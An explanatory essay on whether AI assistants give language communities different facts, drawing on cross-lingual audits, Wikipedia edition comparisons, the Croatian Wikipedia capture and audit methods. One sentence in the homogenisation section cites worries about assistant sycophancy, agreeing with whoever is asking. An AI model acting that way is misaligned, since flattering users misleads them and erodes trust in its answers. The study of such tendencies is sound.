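# Do AI Assistants Give Different Language Communities Different Facts?

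## What a shared factual baseline is and what would break it

People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek about things they once looked up in a search engine, an encyclopedia or a newspaper. These assistants answer in dozens of languages, usually using the same model for all of them, so someone asking in Russian and someone asking in Portuguese might expect the same answer. In many tests they get it, but in others the answer changes with the language of the question.

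Those shifts matter because people who disagree still need some facts in common. A shared factual baseline is the set of factual claims that members of different communities can all take for granted when they argue or negotiate. Two countries on the same river can argue for years over who should have the water and still bargain, provided both accept the same figures for its flow. A language community is the people who get most of their information in one language, wherever they live, so a Russian speaker in Berlin who reads and asks assistants questions in Russian belongs to the Russian-language community. Fragmentation is a lasting increase in factual disagreement between such communities, beyond what would exist without the assistants.

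### One question in two languages

An AI assistant may answer "Who invented the radio?" differently in English and in Russian. Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi, while Russians credit Alexander Popov and hold an annual Radio Day in his honour. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this dispute and twenty like it on eleven models in twelve languages. Popov appeared in 85% of the answers to Russian questions and 48% of the answers in other languages, while Marconi appeared almost always in every language. An English reader is therefore much less likely than a Russian reader to hear about Popov. Neither reader is told anything false, but the answers select differently from the same facts.

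A Russian answer that named Popov as the sole inventor of the radio and an English answer that named Marconi would differ outright on a fact, since both cannot be right. Under 1% of answers about the radio presented a single name as settled. Such answers are more common on other topics, such as insulin, where almost a quarter of the answers credited one claimant and left out the rivals.

Answers can also differ in what they recommend. The journalist Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, asked DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, what to say to a sister who thinks a weekend protest against new labour laws is dangerous. The English replies helped the user reassure the sister. The Chinese replies did too, but they also reliably discouraged the user from going and suggested alternatives such as a lawful petition. The replies differ on what a person ought to do, and two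 communities can disagree about that while agreeing on every fact about the protest.

### How an assistant arrives at an answer

Nobody writes an assistant's facts in by hand. Developers gather an immense quantity of text, mostly from the internet, filter it, and run it through a neural network, a program made of layered connections. The network tries to predict the next piece of text, and the training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections when it gets this wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this stage pre-training and puts its length at weeks or months. If Russian pages on early radio mention Popov more often than English pages do, a Russian question makes the name a likelier continuation. Guey and colleagues think something of this kind may explain their result, though they had no access to the training text. English usually outweighs everything else in it.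 Only about 8% of the pre-training text for Llama 3, a model from Meta, was multilingual text in other languages, as Wang and Suresh (2026) note in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*

Developers then train the model further on preferred behaviour. In one common method, people judge sample answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. This stage affects manner as much as content. It influences whether the model refuses a question, hedges, sets out both sides of a dispute or picks one.

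Many assistants add retrieval, a search for web pages or documents before answering. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant typically rewrites the user's question into one or more search queries, sends them to outside search providers, and may send narrower queries after seeing the first results. The pages it finds can change the answer it would have given from training alone. Some models also work through a question in writing before they reply. Piper noticed Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing this in English and then answering in the user's language, which may be one reason its answers varied so little.

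### Language, place and product

Two people may get different answers because they typed in different languages, live in different countries, or use different assistants. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell which of these caused the difference.

Prompt language is only the language of the question. An assistant can receive the user's location in other ways. ChatGPT's search estimates it from the internet address and can draw on saved memories, so the Russian speaker in Berlin may send a Russian question and a German location at once. Users can also say where they are from. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used such statements to test the effects of language and country separately. The study put ten personal dilemmas to three assistants, in English or in the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two language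 models acting as judges rated the advice from 1 (group-minded) to 5 (individualist). When the stated country stayed the same, switching from English to the local language moved Claude's advice about 0.14 points towards the group-minded end and Gemini's about as far towards the individualist end. GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. These shifts were small, and naming the country generally had a larger effect.

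When a question doesn't name a country, AI assistants tend to assume one based on the language. Wang and Suresh wrote sixty short prompts that named no country, on subjects such as tax, labour protections and public services, and gave them to seven models in English and Chinese. When told to give only one answer, the models applied American rules in 74.5% of the English replies and China's rules in 53.3% of the Chinese replies. A Chinese speaker who works in Canada could therefore get fluent advice based on the wrong country's rules.

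Consistency across languages also depends on the product. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares eight models on Swiss popular votes, with each question in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Mistral did so on 50.0%, so a claim about "AI" in general would be badly wrong for one of the two.

### From different answers to a broken baseline

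The claim that assistants are fragmenting the baseline is really a chain of four claims:

1. Answers differ systematically between languages.
2. People rely on those answers.
3. The beliefs of language communities move apart as a result.
4. Debate or agreement between the communities suffers.

Each needs its own evidence, and the chain fails if any one of them does.

**Systematic difference.** An assistant may answer the same question differently on two occasions in the same language, and this variation can easily be mistaken for a cultural effect. Piper found that ChatGPT, asked which qualities children should have, put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. But DeepSeek, also asked in Chinese, consistently chose tolerance, so Chinese values alone don't explain the difference. The relevant measure is excess divergence, which is the disagreement between answers in two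 languages minus the average variation within each language. If English and Chinese answers disagree on 30% of points, and repeats disagree on 10% in English and 20% in Chinese, the excess is 15 percentage points. An excess near zero over a wide range of questions would mean that this condition for breaking the shared baseline is not met.

That has not happened everywhere. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) had three models rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, ten times each. On a scale from −100 (full agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements) to 100 (full agreement with the pro-Russian ones), the average was −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. Many of the statements concern what was justified or necessary, so the result is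 better evidence that the models' assessments change with language than that the facts they give do.

**Reliance.** About a tenth of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, which also says that people trust chatbots more than their reliability warrants. Use alone is weak evidence of reliance. About half of the American adults who get news this way reported seeing information they thought was inaccurate, so at least some of them read with suspicion. There would be little reliance if people seldom asked about contested matters, or if they habitually checked the answers against other sources. Reliance would also be weaker if bilingual users compared answers across languages, but they have little reason to do so because, as Guey and colleagues point out, users can't tell from an answer that it depends on the language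 of the question.

**Beliefs.** Chupilkin leaves open whether the differing answers change anyone's mind about the war. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign speakers of two languages to use either an assistant or their usual sources, then measure what each group believes some weeks later. If the beliefs of the two language communities were no further apart among assistant users than among the rest, that would count against the idea that differing answers drive beliefs apart. It would count more strongly against it if assistant users' beliefs were closer together, which is possible even when the answers differ.

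**Debate and agreement.** In an outline of deliberative democracy, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists access to relevant information and openness to revising one's views among the conditions for good public reasoning. Communities with incompatible facts would struggle to meet either condition. But many factual disagreements are harmless. A dispute over whether Popov or Marconi invented radio is unlikely to stop a treaty, but a dispute over who attacked first could well do so. Evidence that negotiators use their own experts' figures, whatever their publics believe, would break the link between shared public facts and diplomacy, but not the link between shared facts and public debate. Assistants might also help people reach agreement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* examines a system built on a language model that helps people with diverse viewpoints find common ground.

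### Compared with what?

Language communities disagreed about facts long before chatbots, and Wikipedia's language editions differ from one another. What people learn from an assistant should therefore be compared with what the same people would learn from the sources it replaces, rather than with perfect agreement.

A made-up example shows how much depends on this. Suppose two communities rate some claim about a war on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), and their averages are 20 and 80, a gap of 60. Suppose also that whatever people read moves them a quarter of the way towards its position. If *w* stands for that quarter, then

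gap afterwards = (1 − *w*) × gap before + *w* × gap between the sources.

An assistant that answers 40 in one language and 55 in the other fails a consistency test, but it still brings the communities closer. If they start 60 apart and each moves a quarter of the way toward the answer it receives, the gap shrinks to 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 15, or about 49.

If the assistant has replaced two national presses that sit at 15 and 85, it has reduced disagreement by almost 14 points, because the presses would have widened the gap to 62.5. If it has instead replaced a single international news report that both communities read in faithful translation, it has left people nearly 4 points further apart, because the report would have cut the gap to 45. The same answers can therefore reduce or increase disagreement, depending on which source the assistant replaced. Real cases are more complicated because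 people may trust an assistant more or less than their newspaper, in which case *w* would also differ between the sources.

### Local relevance and reasonable disagreement

A sensible user would want some answers to differ between languages. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) separates universal questions, such as what percentage of the body is water, from culturally adaptive ones, such as what the emergency number is. Universal questions should get the same answer in every language, but a model that gives everyone the American emergency number, 911, would be wrong for most of the world.

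Differences of this kind don't damage the baseline, because they disappear once someone states the missing condition. A Greek and an American can both accept that each country has its own number. The danger is that the assistant omits the condition and guesses the country from the language, as in Wang and Suresh's test. A migrant who follows the wrong country's tax rules is harmed, but that need not make two communities disagree about any fact.

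Under reasonable pluralism, people who accept the same facts still weigh family duty, personal freedom and risk differently, and deliberation exists partly to deal with that. An assistant that gives more cautious advice in one language may reflect such a difference, but it may also reflect a government's wishes, which is why the DeepSeek example is uncomfortable. Not everyone thinks assistants should follow local opinion. Piper thinks an assistant is right to support a daughter's education as much as a son's, whether it is answering in Hindi or English.

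Selection is the hardest case to classify. Guey and colleagues accept that a Russian user may be well served by hearing about Popov. Much depends on whether the answer also tells the reader that others give a different account. If a Russian answer begins with Popov and then covers Marconi, its reader can still argue the question with an Italian. If each language's answer leaves out the other side's claimant, both readers may come away thinking that the other is ignorant or lying, even though neither was told anything false.

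### The rival hypothesis

Assistants might also be doing the reverse, homogenisation, in which all communities get the same account and local knowledge or views drop out. Some writers welcome at least the shared account. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, argues that assistants are a "converging" medium because a central model behaves in much the same way for everyone until they give it context, whereas a social media feed is tailored to each user. Matthews cites the precedent of American network television, which gave most of the country one narrow version of the news. In 1961, for example, the head of CBS dismissed the correspondent Howard K. Smith for speaking up for civil rights protesters. Matthews also worries about sycophancy, assistants' tendency to agree with whoever is asking. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, reject the optimistic view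 because a free product funded by advertising makes money by holding attention.

That argument is mostly about one country and one language. The answers Piper collected varied less across languages than people's views do, and the assistants expressed secular, liberal values even in languages whose typical speakers do not share them. Jeripity Venkata found a similar lean in assistants' advice, which was on average 0.76 points more individualist on the five-point scale than surveys of the users' countries would predict. The gap reached 1.85 points for Nigeria.

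Homogenisation can affect knowledge as well as values. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that models favour common phrasings and dominant perspectives because they are trained to predict likely text, and that people who write with their help then add more such text to the written record. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted the distinct claims that 27 models made about 155 topics. Every model's claims were less varied than those in a modest sample of web search results, although variety had grown over three years. On topics tied to a particular country, what the models had learned in training matched English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language.

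Efforts to make a model's answers more consistent across languages can make it worse at questions with a local answer. Han and colleagues tested four methods of doing this. All four generally improved the model's answers to universal questions but worsened its answers to local ones. The method with the largest loss gained 1.9 points on universal questions and lost 3.4 on local ones.

Fragmentation and homogenisation can also occur in the same product. An assistant may tell Russian readers about Popov and English readers only about Marconi, but give both the same advice about marriage.

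## How much Wikipedia and search results already differ by language

Before AI assistants, people usually looked up quick facts with a search engine, which often led them to Wikipedia. Whether assistants push language communities apart depends partly on how much these older sources already differed by language. Wikipedia is the easier of the two to measure, because anyone can download its text. Volunteers write its 300 or so language editions largely independently, so an article in one language is often not a translation of its counterpart in another. Developers also train assistants on Wikipedia, so its gaps and errors can reach people who never open it.

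### How much the editions have in common

Hecht and Gergle (2010) tested what they call the global consensus hypothesis in *The Tower of Babel Meets Web 2.0*, the first large comparison of Wikipedia's language editions. The hypothesis is that every language's encyclopedia should cover roughly the same concepts in nearly the same way, so any large difference is a fault to repair. Much of the software built on Wikipedia relied on this assumption. One research team, for example, found that the English edition seemed to lack most of the German edition's topics and concluded that the links between the two must be faulty.

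Hecht and Gergle studied 25 of the largest Wikipedia editions as of mid-2009, with about 11 million articles in total, ranging from 96,000 in Hebrew to 3 million in English. They matched articles on the same subject using interlanguage links, which connect, for example, "World War II" in English to "Zweiter Weltkrieg" in German. Starting from an article, their program followed these links in every direction and grouped all the articles it reached as one concept. A Korean article and a Slovak one would be grouped together, even without a direct link, if both were linked to the same English article.

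Most concepts turned out to have an article in only one language, and this was not just because some editions were small.

| Editions compared | Concepts found in one language only | Concepts found in every edition |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 | over 74% | 0.12% |
| Six largest | 77% | 1.5% |
| Three largest (English, German, French) | about 80% | 7% |

The 0.12% is 6,966 concepts, including milk, the periodic table and Britney Spears. English Wikipedia lacked many concepts that other languages covered. It had more than three times as many articles as German Wikipedia but covered only about half of its concepts. German covered 16% of the concepts in English.

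Missing links between articles could have exaggerated these differences, so bilingual coders spent up to five minutes per article looking for counterparts the program had missed. They found them for 2% of articles when comparing Japanese and English and 8% when comparing Italian and English, the lowest and highest rates. Even if the 8% rate applied everywhere, and every missing link joined a single-language concept to an article in another language, 68.2% of concepts would still appear in only one language.

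However, an edition that lacks an article doesn't contradict one that has it. In 2009 only the German edition had an article on the Prinzipalmarkt, a shopping street in Münster, and only the English one had an article on the Lansing Lugnuts, a minor league baseball team. A Finnish reader who has never heard of the Lugnuts would presumably accept that they exist if told. Most of the 74% may be gaps of this kind, so the figure is weak evidence of how often two communities hold incompatible beliefs. Gaps do more harm when the missing fact is relevant to a dispute. If one edition has an article on a massacre and another has none, readers of the second may dismiss any mention of it as propaganda.

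### How similar two articles on one subject are

Two editions can both cover a subject and still tell their readers different things about it. To measure this, Hecht and Gergle compared the links that each article makes to other articles in its own edition, treating them as a rough summary of what the article discusses. If *A* and *B* are the sets of concepts that the two articles link to, then

overlap = (number of concepts in both *A* and *B*) ÷ (number of concepts in the smaller set).

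Suppose an English article on a river links to 100 concepts, a Turkish article on the same river links to 40, and 18 concepts appear in both. The overlap is 18 ÷ 40, or 0.45. Dividing by the smaller number keeps the score from falling just because the Turkish article is short. A stricter measure would divide by all 122 concepts that appear in either article, giving about 0.15.

Across more than 217,000 pairs of articles, the article with more links contained an average of 41% of the links in the other. Every pair was about a concept that had an article in all 25 language editions, so the figure measures agreement on Wikipedia's most widely shared subjects.

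Some of the differences were cultural. The Spanish article on psychology had a section on Latin America's contribution, which the German one lacked. Others came from editing habits. Both articles discussed biology, but only the Spanish one linked to it. Some looked random, and Hecht and Gergle concede that two people from the same culture might also describe a subject differently. The 0.41 figure doesn't show how much more articles differ between languages than within one, because nobody knows how much two independent articles in the same language would overlap.

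A second experiment came closer to separating the effect of language from chance. Hecht and Gergle used a program that scores how closely two ideas are related by comparing the Wikipedia articles in which the words for them appear. They gave it 10,000 random articles from each of ten language editions and had it score 2,000 pairs of ideas, then repeated this with 16 random samples from the English edition. Excluding pairs that matched an idea with itself, the scores from different languages had an average correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.42 for the English samples. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) Language therefore made a difference beyond random sampling, although some of that difference may reflect grammar because the program counts words.

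### When the editions give different values

Neither experiment looked for conflicting statements. Cappa, Kong and colleagues (2025) did so on a small scale in *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables*, using the tables in nine geography articles in English, German, Chinese, Italian and Dutch. They matched the rows using Wikidata, a database that gives each mountain or lake the same identifier in every language, and classified the problems they found as wrong, outdated or missing values.

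The death rate on K2, the world's second-highest mountain, is an example of a conflict between languages. The Chinese table gave 29.5% and the Italian one 26.5%. The German table listed 80 deaths and 302 ascents, which is also about 26.5%, so it agreed with the Italian one. The height of Everest is an example of an outdated value. The English edition gave 8,849 metres and another edition gave 8,848. Cappa and colleagues attributed the difference to the mountain's growth, but a newer survey is a more likely reason, because at their figure of 2 millimetres a year Everest would take 500 years to grow a metre.

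The study counted only one of these three problems, missing information. The nine articles had 55 tables in English and 10 in Dutch. In the main tables, 22.9% of all columns had gaps, and German had the highest rate, at 38%. Editors also recorded different things. For example, only the Dutch edition noted new routes and winter ascents in a table of climbers who had reached all fourteen peaks above 8,000 metres.

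The study doesn't report how often two filled-in values disagreed, even for mountains. It does suggest that many conflicts have mundane causes, such as an editor not having updated an old figure. Such errors are easy to fix once someone notices them, and few people have a motive to defend them.

### What readers notice when they see several editions

These differences would matter less if readers routinely compared editions. Two research tools have made the comparison easy, and trials of the tools show what people expected to find.

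The earlier tool, which Bao, Hecht and colleagues (2012) describe in *Omnipedia*, combined up to 25 editions. A user who looked up "Conspiracy theory" saw a circle for each topic that any edition's article mentioned, coloured by language. Clicking on a circle showed the relevant passage from each edition in machine translation. Because an article may discuss a topic without linking to it, the tool also searched the text for unlinked mentions. The Spanish article on conspiracy theories, for example, mentioned UFOs but had no link to the article about them. Including such mentions raised the number of topics per article by about half, partly because editions have different rules on linking dates. The 0.41 overlap relied on links alone, so it may make articles look less alike than they were. Even after this correction, an average of only 15.9% of the topics in a subject's articles appeared in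 every language that covered the subject, and English lacked about 60% of the topics.

Twenty-seven people explored the tool for half an hour each. About half had never seen a Wikipedia in a language other than English. Some looked for disagreements between editions on subjects such as the "War on Terror", or the Holocaust in German, Hebrew and Polish, but in most cases they did not find the extreme differences they had expected. One participant thought the German edition would play down Siemens's support for the Nazis, but found that its passage was the most detailed of all. A few volunteers briefly reading translated snippets can't show that the editions agree on contested history, but their experience suggests that editions can have little overlap in topics and still give broadly compatible accounts.

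The newer tool, *WikiGap* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), works inside the ordinary English page. It uses a language model to split the English, French, Russian and Chinese versions of an article into single facts. For each foreign fact, the system finds the three English facts closest in meaning, and the model judges whether the foreign fact follows from any of them. If it doesn't, the system counts it as missing from the English article. The tool underlines the nearest English sentence and shows the translated fact in a side panel, with a link to the original. The system found 84 facts in the Chinese article on Philippine adobo, a stew, that the English one lacked.

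Twenty-one people used the tool to answer ten multiple-choice questions about one dish, and used ordinary Wikipedia, its language menu and Google Translate to answer ten about another. They got 91% right with the tool and 73% without it, and took about 12 minutes instead of 21. The test favoured the tool, because Wang and colleagues wrote the questions from facts it displays. The results show that people can use such a tool, but not that they would seek out other languages' accounts of a war.

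Several participants had assumed that all language versions of an article were the same. This assumption may also shape how editors work. In a 2011 survey that Wang and colleagues cite, 93% of Wikipedia's editors said they read the English edition, though English was a primary language for only 52%. Many people in smaller language communities already get some of their facts in English, so a baseline that compares two editions probably overstates the difference in what their communities have read.

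### How one edition went wrong

Editors can also make an edition diverge deliberately. Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can understand one another, but each language has had its own Wikipedia since the early 2000s, alongside an older one in Serbo-Croatian. From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition. They gave it a far-right slant, reversed other editors' changes and blocked those who objected.

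The clearest example is Wikipedia's coverage of Jasenovac, a camp where the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War, murdered Serbs, Jews and Roma. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reports that the English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave deniers' low estimates of the death toll the same weight as historians' figures. According to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, the Croatian edition also claimed that the European Union had used propaganda to trick Croatians into joining.

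The Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia accounts of Jasenovac were fragmented in the full sense, at least in the source. A Croatian and a Serb who had each learned about Jasenovac from their own edition would have disagreed about what the place was, and both could have cited an encyclopedia. The Everest figures differ by only a metre, and either side would accept a correction.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, partly blamed the decision to create separate national editions. But the Serbian and Bosnian editions came out of the same split, and nobody took them over. To find out why, Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people, most of them editors or administrators of the Croatian and Serbian editions. They concluded that a combination of three conditions explained the difference.

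One factor was each edition's value as a target for capture. The Croatian and Serbian editions each had a large readership that cared about national history. The Bosnian edition had far fewer readers, and interviewees described the Serbo-Croatian one as a refuge for people tired of nationalist quarrels. This may explain why nobody captured the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, but it can't explain why nobody captured the Serbian one.

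The Serbian edition spread power more widely than the Croatian one. One of its founders recalled offering administrator rights to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, and the right to appoint administrators to anyone who stayed for two. This produced a politically mixed group that no faction dominated. In the Croatian edition, one man was for a time practically the only active user who could appoint administrators, and newcomers rose through personal ties. The group in charge made decisions in private chats. Its members also held the posts that let them inspect users' technical data, which Wikipedia uses to detect people who run several accounts. According to one interviewee, someone in such a post eventually fabricated data.

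The third condition was a lack of formal rules. The Croatian edition had no procedure for removing administrators and no detailed policy on when they could block someone, while the Serbian edition had both. Serbia also had an established local Wikimedia organisation, which brought outside attention.

The account fits the facts, but it rests on one captured edition, one that wasn't captured, and interviewees' memories of events up to two decades old. It can't show whether any one of the three conditions would have been enough. Kharazian and colleagues point to similar complaints about the Azerbaijani, Chechen, Hindi and Japanese editions, so the Croatian case may not be unique.

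Volunteers did most of the work of reversing it. Editors had complained since about 2007, and newspapers were covering the story by 2010. A community process banned the group's leader from all Wikimedia projects in November 2020, according to *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. By then many of the other administrators had lost their posts. The Foundation published its own investigation in June 2021, when editors who had left were returning and rewriting articles. It warned that the banned administrators might come back under new names, and recommended that the Croatian community consider rejoining the Serbo-Croatian edition. By July 2022 the Croatian edition had basic rules for administrators, but its blocking policy was still a draft that October.

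Wikipedia editions can also differ about a war without distortion on this scale. Kharazian and colleagues cite a 2013 comparison by Rogers of articles on Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Bosniaks in 1995. The Dutch article concentrated on the "fall" of the town, which Dutch peacekeepers had been guarding, and the English one on the massacre that followed. The Croatian and Bosnian articles called it genocide, while an early Serbian version played down the killings. The Dutch and English accounts can both be true, but the early Serbian one was incompatible with the rest.

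### Search results and maps

Search engines influence which of these accounts a person sees. A Croatian editor told Kharazian and colleagues that Google favours the national editions according to the searcher's location, so the Serbo-Croatian edition is "invisible" to most Croatian internet users. Those users could read its articles without difficulty if they came across them.

That is one editor's impression, not a measurement. It also doesn't separate the effect of a query's language from the effect of the searcher's location. To separate them, a researcher would have to send matched queries in several languages from one location, then queries in one language from several locations, and repeat every search to see how much results vary between identical searches. Even then, different lists of links would not prove that people had learned different facts, because pages in different languages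 may contain the same facts.

An article can describe both sides of a border dispute, but an online map has to put the line somewhere or mark it as disputed. *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023) notes that Google Maps has drawn complaints about its borders from more than one political actor. A company could try to avoid such complaints by showing each country the border it prefers. The map would then depend on the user's location, not their language. Russian and German speakers in Berlin would see the same map, while a Russian speaker in Moscow would see a different one.

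### What a reader can check

Despite their faults, these older sources show readers a good deal about where their information comes from. A results page lists several publishers, so a reader can at least see that more than one account exists. A Wikipedia article has references, links to versions in other languages, a talk page where editors argue about it, and a record of every change. Critics of the Croatian edition could compare its article on Jasenovac with the German one and show when the wording had changed. Without the record of changes, it would have been much harder to prove that a small group was responsible.

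An assistant usually gives the reader one account in one language. It may list the pages it used if it searched the web, but it has no such list if it answered from training alone. In both cases, the reader has no menu linking to the answer a Serbian speaker would have received and no public history of how the answer has changed. A slant like the Croatian one could therefore be harder to spot in an assistant, even if it were milder.

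Still, few people use Wikipedia's language menu or its public edit histories. Half of Bao and colleagues' participants had never followed the menu to another edition, and the group ran the Croatian edition for a decade even though its edit history was public throughout. Such records mainly allow a few determined people to find a problem and prove it to everyone else.

The WikiGap trial also showed that seeing the differences can push people toward Wikipedia or toward chatbots. One participant came to value Wikipedia more, because it cites its sources and ChatGPT "sometimes just makes things up". Another was dismayed by how much the English edition left out, and expected to rely more on chatbots, which seemed to have all the information in one place. Wang and colleagues point out that this is not entirely true, since a model often fails to produce in one language a fact it learned in another.

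---

This note is for the editor, not for print. This section leaves out Luo, Puett and Smith, although the brief asks for them. The researcher marked the page for their article "check before use" because what appears to be the same article was ruled out elsewhere, with an instruction not to look for another copy. Nothing here shows that anyone has cleared it. If you clear it, its findings belong under "Search results and maps".

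## How to test whether an assistant answers differently by language

An assistant generates its answers on request, so finding out whether language changes them takes an experiment. In a cross-lingual audit, a researcher asks an assistant matched questions in several languages and compares the answers. The researcher spends most of the effort making sure that only the language changes.

### Choosing the claims

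An audit's result applies only to questions like the ones in it. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues. On the seven issues that involved countries with different languages, the models reversed their stance between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, backed Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish. But the researchers chose the issues because they are disputed, so we can't use the figure to estimate how often an ordinary question about health or history gets a different answer.

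Hand-picked disputes can show whether language ever changes an answer. To estimate how often it does, a researcher has to define a population of questions and sample from it fairly. The ideal population might be every question users asked in a given month, but only the company that runs the assistant can see those. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* covered nearly all of a smaller population, using 48 of 50 Swiss federal votes from a five-year period. Chupilkin acknowledges that the topics in the 112-language Ukraine audit are not a random sample of any defined set of claims.

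Auditors should also include questions that nobody disputes, such as the length of a river, to see how much answers differ when politics isn't involved. Choosing all the questions before collecting answers helps auditors avoid keeping only those that produced a difference.

The auditor must also choose between forced-choice and open answers. A forced choice, such as yes or no, is easy to count, but few people use an assistant that way, and the options can influence the reply. An open answer shows what a user would see and what the assistant leaves out, but someone has to score it. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) describes a compromise for short factual questions. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, let the models answer freely, converted the answers to a standard English form and counted how often each one appeared.

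### Translating the questions

Where official translations exist, a test can use the text that citizens read. For example, the Swiss government publishes its voting booklets in all four national languages. Where none exist, the auditor translates every question from one original and checks the result by back-translation. A second translator, who has not seen the original, translates the question back into the original language, and someone compares the result with the original.

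Models can do much of the work of translating test questions and checking the translations. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), Google's Gemini translated the questions, translated them back without seeing the originals, and compared the results. A model that does every step may miss its own errors, so the researchers had an OpenAI model review every translation. People then checked 2,000 items and found no failures.

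Back-translation can miss wording that sounds awkward to native speakers, because a good translator may turn a clumsy sentence back into a clear one. *RealityTest* (2026) back-translated its survey materials, yet 18.9% of Chinese respondents and 13.3% of Hindi respondents rated the wording as notably awkward. The rates for English, French and Spanish were between 6.7% and 9.0%.

For that reason, bilingual people should read at least a sample. *XHotpotQA* (2026) describes a thorough design in which two bilingual reviewers check each item and a third settles disagreements. They grade errors by their effect, from cosmetic to making the original answer wrong, and only cosmetic errors may stay in the corrected version. They also judge each item as a whole, because a name can appear in two different forms even when every sentence reads well.

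Checking a random sample takes less work. In *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), reviewers sorted 50 randomly chosen items per language into meaning preserved, minor shift and major shift. A sample of that size can rule out widespread errors but not occasional ones. Even if none of the 50 items has a major shift, the true rate of major shifts could be as high as 6%.

### Holding everything else fixed

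Auditors can question an assistant through its app or through its programming interface (API), which lets software send questions directly to the model. The API is cheaper and gives more control over the model version and settings, but it may not give the answers that users get. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways. Answers through the API were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate. They were also more repeatable. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the apps. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the figures were 96.5% and 90.9%.

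An auditor who measures within-language variation through the API and subtracts it from differences found in the app will tend to subtract too little. Auditors should take both measurements in the app or both through the API.

The controls that Wang and colleagues used would suit a language audit too:

- They created new accounts on the same subscription plan and turned off chat history and memory.
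- They opened a fresh chat for every question, and a fresh browser profile for every run.
- They sent all requests from one network, which also holds the apparent location fixed.
- They turned off web search in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no such switch, so they told it not to search.
- They submitted matching prompts within seconds of each other, so that an update could not affect only one side of the comparison.
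- They ran every question five times, rotating the runs among accounts.

An auditor comparing languages should also keep the app's menus and the browser in one language, or report the effect of changing them separately.

Turning retrieval off shows what the model learned in training, while leaving it on shows what most users would get. With retrieval on, answers can change from day to day as new pages appear, so the auditor should save the pages the assistant used. Running both versions shows how much of any difference comes from the search.

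The model version is harder to hold fixed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that companies often update models without announcing it, so a model can change while its name stays the same. The auditor should record the date and time of every answer, and the exact version where the interface shows it.

### Repeating each question

Assistants choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0, the model almost always picks the most likely next word, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. The auditor can measure this ordinary variation by repeating each question in the same language, then subtract it from the difference between languages to find the excess divergence.

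For a yes/no question the subtraction has a simple result. Suppose the assistant says yes with probability *p* in one language and *q* in the other. One answer from each language will disagree if the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse:

between = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*

Two answers in the first language disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), since either one can be the yes. In the second language the probability is 2*q*(1 − *q*). The average of the two is

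within = *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) = *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*²

Subtracting this average from the disagreement between languages cancels the *p* + *q* and leaves

excess = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*p* − *q*)²

Say an assistant answers yes 90% of the time in English and 60% of the time in Turkish. The chance that an English answer differs from a Turkish one is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. The chance that two answers in the same language differ is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 for English and 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 for Turkish, an average of 0.33. Disagreement between languages therefore exceeds the average within languages by 0.42 − 0.33 = 0.09, which equals (0.9 − 0.6)².

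An auditor who collected one answer per language would find disagreement on 42% of such questions and might attribute all of it to language, though most of it is ordinary variation. If the assistant instead said yes 60% of the time in both languages, single answers would disagree more often, 48% of the time, even though language made no difference.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem. An assistant with a 0.9 probability of saying yes in one language and 0.6 in the other would say yes in both, which hides a real difference. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, it would give opposite answers even though the difference is trivial. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* reports one answer per language at temperature 0, so readers can't tell from its consistency figures whether a changed answer reflects a large shift or a near-tie.

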